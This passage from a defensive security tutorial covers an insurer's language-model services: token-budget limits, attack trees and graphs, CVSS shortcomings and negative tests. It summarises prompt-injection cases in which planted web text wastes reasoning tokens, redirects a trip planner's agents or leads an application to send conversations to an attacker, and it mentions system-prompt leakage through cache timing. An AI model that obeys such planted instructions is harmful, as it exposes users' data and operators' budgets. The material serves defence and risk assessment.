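Zhou and colleagues' result partly reflects their search terms, which came from security research and could easily have missed papers that present fair scheduling as a matter of performance. Wang and colleagues cite one fair scheduling system, VTC, which divides an engine's capacity between users. Engineers have also built relevant controls into products such as vLLM, which lets operators limit the context length, the answer length and the number of requests that run together. So although Zhou and colleagues'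 collection contains no defence that researchers designed and tested against someone trying to exhaust a service or its budget, operators do have some protection.

Newer work hasn't closed that gap. Kumar and colleagues tested existing defences against *OverThink* and found them largely ineffective or harmful to the model's performance on its task. A filter could recognise a generic puzzle pasted into a page, but when the attacker wove the puzzle into facts the model needed, removing it could remove those facts too. Wang and colleagues discuss countermeasures to Fill and Squeeze but leave a much larger evaluation to future work.

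Defences against other kinds of prompt injection may not stop attacks that waste tokens. CaMeL stops planted text from adding steps to a plan, but its quarantined model still has to read the text and could generate thousands of tokens trying to solve a puzzle in it. The operator therefore needs to enforce a token limit outside the model.

### How each limit fails

| Control | What it limits | How an attacker gets around it | How it can shut out honest users |
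|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget per customer | Total work over a day or month | Several accounts, or many requests at once | Someone else uses up the customer's budget |
| Memory quota per customer | Cache held at one time | Several customers who fill their quotas together | Documents longer than the quota cannot run |
| Output cap | Length of one answer, including reasoning | Long prompts and parallel requests | Incomplete or empty answers |
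| Fair queue per customer | Each customer's share of processing | A separate share for every false account | Long documents may wait too long |
| Time limit | Duration of one request | A steady stream of shorter requests | Requests expire while they wait |
| Spending alarm | Time until someone notices | Fast spending before the bill updates | An automatic cut-off stops everyone on the account |

Token budgets are better than request limits because they track work more closely. But an answer's length isn't known when the gateway admits a request. If the gateway deducts tokens only afterwards, a customer with 1,000 tokens left can send 50 requests at once, all of which pass the check, and use 400,000 tokens if each request takes 8,000. The gateway should instead reserve the prompt's length plus the output cap for each request, then return the unused tokens when the request finishes. If the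 output cap is high, however, a customer who wants 50 short answers may have requests refused because the reservations use up the budget.

An attacker can also deny a customer service by using up its token budget. Suppose a garage has 500,000 tokens a day and a summary normally takes 1,000, so the budget covers 500 summaries. If someone plants puzzles in the garage's reports and each summary takes 46 times as many tokens, the budget covers only 10. The insurer's bill stays within its limit, but the garage can't submit the rest of its claims. A thief with a stolen key can also lock the garage out by using up its budget. Moving a customer who exceeds the budget to a slower queue is safer than refusing every request, provided the slow queue has its own upper limit.

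Memory quotas address Fill and Squeeze most directly. Wang and colleagues note that limiting each organisation to less than the full cache stops any one of them from filling it alone. With a quota of 5% of the 40 GB cache, an organisation can hold about 15,000 tokens, so it can't process a single 20,000-token document. Raising the quota to 10% allows the document, but then ten organisations can fill the cache together.

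**Output caps** also prevent the long answers that fill the cache, and they are easy to set for narrow tasks. They work badly for reasoning models if one cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, because a planted puzzle may use up the whole allowance before the model writes anything the user can see. Kumar and colleagues warn that customers may pay for these empty responses.

**Fair queues** stop one large request from blocking every small one behind it. But if a service has 10 honest customers and 40 false accounts, dividing capacity equally among accounts gives the attacker 80% of it. Running requests also keep their memory, so later tokens may still arrive slowly. Wang and colleagues add that an aggressive policy can starve honest users who submit long documents.

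If a **time limit** starts when a request arrives, honest customers' requests may time out in the queue while the attacker's are running. The customers' software may then retry automatically and lengthen the queue. A separate limit on running time avoids some of this, but the engine also has to stop computing when that limit expires. Otherwise the customer gets an error while the GPU keeps working on an answer nobody will receive.

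Spending alarms only help if someone can act before the money is spent, and bills from stolen keys can grow within minutes. They also can't detect an attack on a self-hosted model, which has no per-token bill. The insurer should set its alarms on GPU time, cache use and the number of evictions.

The insurer can easily combine these limits because its summaries are short and similar. It could cap each prompt and its answer at a combined 8,192 tokens, let each garage run four requests at a time, and send longer reports to a separate overnight queue. In the 40 GB example, one garage could then occupy about 11% of the cache, so ten garages would be needed to fill it. The insurer's contracts with the garages also make false accounts unlikely.

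To test the combination, the analyst uses one garage account to send the heaviest load the rules allow, while a second account submits ordinary claims. The second garage's claims should still finish within the time the insurer promised. The analyst then uses up the first garage's budget and checks that an urgent claim from that garage still gets through.

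## Joining weaknesses into attack paths and choosing what to fix first

The tests so far would leave the insurer with a long list of weaknesses, including an open management port, garage keys that thieves could steal, a photo parser with an unpatched flaw, and a classifier that anyone with a key can imitate. To decide which to fix first, the insurer needs to know which weaknesses an attacker could combine and how likely each combination is to succeed.

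### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree, a method the security researcher Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. At the insurer, the root might be "obtain the photo classifier". An OR branch lists alternatives, any of which is enough, such as reading the weights or copying the model through queries. An AND branch lists conditions that must all hold. Some trees also record order, since a thief must get a garage's key before using it to send photos. The leaves are concrete steps that an analyst can test.

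If two branches of an attack tree need the same stolen key, the tree shows the theft twice, and an analyst may count it twice. An attack graph can show the theft once, with arrows to everything it makes possible.

In the older kind of attack graph, each node represents the state of the whole network, so twenty true-or-false facts produce more than a million possible states. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) explains that attribute graphs avoid this growth by giving each vulnerability, precondition or consequence its own node. Tools that use attribute graphs usually assume that attackers never lose an advantage they have gained, which is not quite true of a key that the insurer can revoke.

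MulVAL, an open-source tool, builds attribute graphs automatically. It needs four inputs, according to *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022): known vulnerabilities, the configuration of the machines and network, the security policy, and rules for how attacks work. A simplified rule for the insurer's management port could look like this:

runsCode(attacker, engine) :- reaches(attacker, port), manages(port, engine), noCredentials(port), loadsCode(engine).

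The symbol ":-" means "is true if", and the commas mean "and". If all four conditions on the right hold, MulVAL adds the statement on the left as a new fact. That fact may satisfy a condition of another rule, such as one for reading the weights. MulVAL continues until no rule adds a new fact.

The rule also shows that the insurer can remove the step by blocking the port, requiring credentials or refusing model files that contain code.

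### Extending MulVAL to machine learning

MulVAL's original rules treat training data like any other file, although someone who changes it can influence a model on another machine. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) captures such effects by adding facts about models, datasets, training jobs and monitoring, and rules for attacks on them. Under these rules, an attacker knows a model if they can read its file or if the model is public, as Gmail's file-type model was. A rule for poisoning has ten preconditions, including write access to the training data and a model that its operator retrains regularly.

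The extension calculates the risk of a path as its likelihood multiplied by its impact. It gives an ordinary software vulnerability a likelihood of 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71, depending on the attack's complexity rating in CVSS version 2. For attacks on models, eight experts compared pairs of attributes, judging, for example, which kind of access is harder to obtain. They rated attacks that need only queries as the most severe, and poisoning lower because it requires write access. The extension treats facts that aren't vulnerabilities as certain.

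Where a step needs several conditions, the method multiplies their likelihoods. Where either of two routes is enough, it calculates

P(a or b) = P(a) + P(b) − P(a) × P(b).

Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the extension on a simplified network with eight components, which produced two attack paths. In the first, a client queries the prediction service until it finds an input that the model gets wrong. This path has a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so its risk is 0.2. In the second, an attacker takes over a web server (likelihood 0.71), exploits a database flaw (0.61) and poisons the training data (0.35). Its impact is twice as large, but its risk is only 0.1, so the method gives the first path priority.

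That recommendation depends on one questionable number. The paper's formula gives 0.71 for the poisoning step, but the demonstration uses 0.35. Using the formula's values reverses the order, with a risk of 0.203 for the second path and 0.201 for the first. The demonstration's value makes more sense, because the formula gives the lowest likelihood to the attacks that perform best. Even so, a ranking that a single table entry can reverse is not reliable enough for an operator to depend on.

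Bitton and colleagues designed the network themselves and limited the analysis to one threat and two attack techniques, so that readers could follow the graph. They did not compare the results with real attacks or an independent analysis. The demonstration shows that the tool can join ordinary flaws and attacks on models in one path, but not that its rankings are accurate.

ATAG extends MulVAL to applications where several language model agents work together. In one of its two case studies, an attacker's text gets a trip planner's research agent to visit a malicious website, and the itinerary agent then sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. ATAG correctly joined these steps, but Gandhi and colleagues had written the rules for this scenario themselves, so the case study doesn't show that the tool can find an attack its users haven't thought of.

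### Using language models to build the graph

Writing rules by hand takes time, and several tools from 2026 use language models for part of the work. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, used models to help write MulVAL rules and used ordinary scanners to supply the facts. They tested the result on 54 web security exercises with known vulnerabilities.

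The tool produced a graph that reached the attacker's goal for every exercise, in a median of 24.9 seconds. However, the graphs contained only 53.7% of the true vulnerability types on average, and about five in six paths were unrelated to them. The graphs for 28 exercises (51.9%) contained all of the true types. The graphs for the other 26 must therefore have averaged only about 4%, so most of them probably contained none. Reaching the goal is therefore no evidence that a path is real. Stevanovic and Wachter checked the rules partly by hand and describe the method as semi-automated.

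*CVE2AP* (2026) adds an automatic check. A language model turns a CVE description into a formal attack path, and a planning program tests whether the steps lead to the goal. If they don't, the model gets the error and tries again. The check can catch a missing precondition, but it can't show whether the insurer's port is open.

ThreatForest, a tool from Amazon, builds attack trees from an application's source code. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on seven sample applications. A panel of language models rated the results, and human experts reviewed them. The threats, trees and remedies scored between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. The tool scored only 0.29 at matching each step to a known attack technique, while a single request to the same language model scored 0.63. The tool also produced an average of 240 attack steps per application, which is still a lot for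 someone to read.

Language models also seem better at outlining attacks than at working out the details. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four documented attacks on cars, after removing each attack from the reference material. The models could produce high-level scenarios for unfamiliar vehicles, but experts had to supply the technical details. One of the study's scores counts every step after the first invalid one as a failure, which is sensible for any attack path because a single impossible step breaks it.

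An analyst can use these tools to suggest paths and then test each step on the real system. At the insurer, someone with a network diagram and the results of the earlier tests can probably draw the important paths in an afternoon.

### Three paths to the insurer's classifier

Suppose the attacker wants either the photo classifier's weights or a copy good enough for preparing misleading photos. The probabilities in this example are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds within a year, given that the earlier steps on its path have succeeded.

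| Path | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Management port reachable (0.3), weights read (0.8) | 0.24 |
| B | Partner garage's key stolen (0.2), parser flaw exploited (0.25), weights read (0.9) | 0.045 |
| C | The same key stolen (0.2), model copied by queries (0.5) | 0.10 |

Adding the three results gives 0.385, which is too high because more than one path may succeed in the same year. B and C also share the stolen key, so the analyst first works out what happens after the theft. B's remaining steps succeed with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and C's with 0.5. The chance that at least one of the two works is

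1 − (1 − 0.225) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6125.

Multiplying by the 0.2 chance of theft gives 0.1225 for B and C together. An analyst who treated them as unrelated paths would get 0.1405. If path A is independent of the theft, the chance that at least one of the three paths succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.1225) = 0.333.

Closing the management port lowers the total to 0.1225. Fixing the parser lowers it only to 0.316, because the thief can still copy the model through queries. Closing the port therefore reduces the total about 12 times as much.

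These figures assume that a fix works completely. If a firewall rule only reduces the chance of reaching the port from 0.3 to 0.03, the total is 0.144 instead of 0.1225. That is still far better than fixing only the parser.

Some tools combine paths differently. Gandhi and colleagues give a goal the score of its riskiest path. The insurer's total would then be 0.24, and fixing the parser would appear to achieve nothing. This method identifies the easiest path but can't show the value of closing any other.

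### How the ranking changes with the guesses

The next table shows the total, rounded to two decimal places, under two other assumptions. In the second column, the insurer has learned that the port is harder to reach. In the third, the attacker is a dishonest garage, which doesn't have to steal a key.

| Fix | Original guesses | Port reachable with probability 0.05 | Attacker already has a key |
|---|---|---|---|
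| None | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Close the port | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Fix the parser | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Prevent copying by queries | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Prevent key theft | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Each column has a different best fix. It is securing the port under the original guesses, preventing key theft when the port is hard to reach, and limiting queries when the attacker is a partner. The insurer should therefore run the calculation separately for each kind of attacker it considers plausible.

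The analyst can also work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. If the other guesses keep their original values, closing the port is better than preventing key theft as long as the chance of reaching the port is above about 0.15. That chance depends on whether an attacker will get into the office network, which remains a judgement, and whether an office computer can reach the port, which a connection test can show in minutes. Running the test is a better use of time than arguing about whether the parser flaw should be rated 0.25 or 0.3.

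The paths differ in how much damage they do. Code running on the server might also reach policyholders' statements, whereas copying the classifier reveals none of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A and B would each cost the insurer €500,000 and C would cost €50,000. The expected losses are then €120,000 for A, €22,500 for B and €5,000 for C. B now ranks above C, although it is less than half as likely.

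Estimates of attackers' effort also go out of date. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer AI models got further than earlier ones in simulated network attacks with many dependent steps. If such tools raised the chance of exploiting the parser flaw from 0.25 to 0.75, the total would rise from 0.333 to 0.367. Fixing the parser would then reduce the total about three times as much as before, though the port would still be the first thing to fix. Each estimate should have a date and a short reason, so that a reviewer can check whether the reason still holds.

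### Why CVSS scores alone mislead

If the insurer ranked its problems by CVSS score, the parser flaw would be the only item on the list, perhaps with a score of 9.8, because it is the only one with a CVE number. The open port is a configuration mistake at one company, a stolen key is not a software flaw, and copying a model uses the service as intended. Yet in the original example, the parser flaw contributes least to the total.

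FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity, not risk. Operators can adjust a score for their own environment, but it still describes one vulnerability at a time. For example, NVIDIA rated one of the flaws used in the Triton takeover only medium.

CVSS is even less informative about attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, cite research by Bahar and Wazan showing that version 3.1 gives individual attacks of this kind very similar scores. They propose scoring whole paths instead, and demonstrate the method on a hypothetical healthcare assistant. Each step gets the part of a CVSS score that measures how easy an attack is:

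E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.

The standard assigns a number to each factor. When an attacker can choose between routes, the method uses the easiest one, and it rates each path by its hardest step. It scores impact only at the goal. This avoids counting the same damage at every step and lets an analyst reuse the score for a stolen session in paths with different goals.

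In the healthcare example, an attacker can take over the assistant's prompts in five ways, so a strong control on one of them may achieve little. Requiring a second login factor reduces the score for hijacking a user's account from 2.84 to 1.23, and short-lived sessions reduce it to 0.71. The score for the whole path remains 3.89, because infecting the user's computer is still just as easy.

One of the method's rules can make a defence look better than it is. If an attacker has two easy routes and the operator makes one of them difficult, the method also treats the next step as difficult. In the paper's example, this lowers that step's score from about 2.8 to 1.6. But the next step is no harder than before for a sensible attacker, who would take the route that is still easy.

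Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate the cost of each control from 1 to 4, which helps in choosing what to fix first. At the insurer, closing the port would be cheap, but issuing certificates to hundreds of garages would not. A cheap fix with a modest effect may come before an expensive one with a larger effect, especially if the insurer can finish the cheap one the same day.

CVSS is still useful for comparing software flaws in similar positions. If two decoders read the same photos in the same process and each has a flaw, the insurer can patch the flaw with the higher score first.

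### Defences that fail in combination

Zhou and colleagues describe an application that retrieves web pages and calls a commercial language model through a reseller. Instructions on an attacker's page enter the prompt, and the application then sends the conversation to an address the attacker controls. Another customer on the same server also recovers the application's system prompt from cache timing, and the reseller substitutes a cheaper model and overcounts tokens. Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluating defences at only one boundary gives little assurance about the whole system.

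Strictly, only the first two events form an attack path, since the cache attack and the reseller's fraud don't depend on them. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how little a single defence covers. A perfect filter for instructions in web pages would stop the data theft but not the timing leak or the false bill.

A more serious problem arises when one component undermines another's protection. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Debenedetti and colleagues showing that parts of the system around a model, such as output filters and the removal of duplicate training data, can leak private information. A privacy guarantee that holds for the model alone may therefore fail for the whole service. For instance, if an output filter blocks text from the training set, a blocked answer may reveal that the text was in the set.

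Several controls can also depend on the same fact. The insurer uses each garage's identity to separate caches, limit photos and tokens, and decide which claims the garage may look up. A thief with a garage's key gets that garage's cache, allowances and access rights. If two controls each fail 10% of the time, both would fail together 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if a stolen key caused every failure.

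To test for this, the analyst gives a tester one stolen credential or one compromised container, leaves all the defences on, and sees how far the tester can get. Few researchers test even single defences this way. In Zhou and colleagues' collection of 120 studies, researchers evaluated defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluated attacks on them.

### Deciding when the work is finished

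A weakness isn't fixed until someone has repeated the attack step and seen it fail. The insurer therefore needs a negative test for every crossing in its diagram, meaning a test that passes when the system refuses or prevents something. Each test needs an owner with the authority to stop a release.

| Crossing | Negative test | Owner | Rerun after a change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage to gateway | A revoked key gets no answer | Gateway lead | Gateway or key system |
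| Gateway to engines | Another machine in the cluster can't query an engine | Platform lead | Engine or network |
| One garage to another | Text that another garage has sent gets no faster answer than new text | Inference lead | Engine or cache settings |
| Repair report to prompt | A planted instruction doesn't change a payment | Claims software lead | Model, prompt or claims program |
| Garage to insurer | A marked test claim is absent from the logs after the agreed period | Data protection officer | Engine or logging |
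| Supplier to model store | The loader refuses a file with one changed byte | Model operations lead | Engine or loading script |
| Office network to management port | An office computer can't connect | Network lead | Network or engine |
| Models to claims program | The program rejects a payment above the invoice | Claims software lead | Model or claims program |

The owner should be a named person, because members of a team can each leave a failed test to someone else. Every negative test also needs a matching request that should succeed, such as the ordinary claim the analyst sends after each change to the cluster's network rules.

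A language model may ignore a planted instruction 99 times and follow it the next time, whereas a firewall either blocks a connection or doesn't. The insurer therefore has to decide in advance how many trials to run and what failure rate it can accept. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This result applies only to the kinds of instruction tested and the current version of the model.

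The owner reruns the relevant tests and the analyst updates the attack paths after each change to the engine, model or network. A new connection between two machines may join steps that were harmless on their own.

*STAF* (2025) uses language models to turn attack trees for vehicles into executable security tests. A similar tool could produce the tests from the insurer's trees, though a person would have to check that each test attempts the right step and can fail.

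Regulators may also want to see these records. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned data and models, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The required technical documentation includes the cybersecurity measures and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so a table with named owners is a good start.

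Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The insurer's photo classifier probably falls under neither article, since the Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not car repair claims. The supplier of the insurer's language model might fall under Article 55. The Act's duties start on different dates for different systems, so an operator has to check which ones already apply.

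NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems and define who is responsible for managing the risks. Neither the framework nor the two articles prescribes a particular attack graph or an acceptable probability. An operator has to explain why its tests fit its own system, and it does so with the dated estimates and test results.

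Compliance still leaves a gap for companies that buy access to a hosted model. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers how a customer can verify that the provider serves and bills for the model in the contract. If the model's weights are public, a customer can test which model is being served without the provider's help, by comparing a sample of the service's answers with answers from the original weights. With about ten samples per prompt, such a test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. For a closed model, the customer can only check whether the answers have changed since an earlier sample, and neither test can verify the bill.
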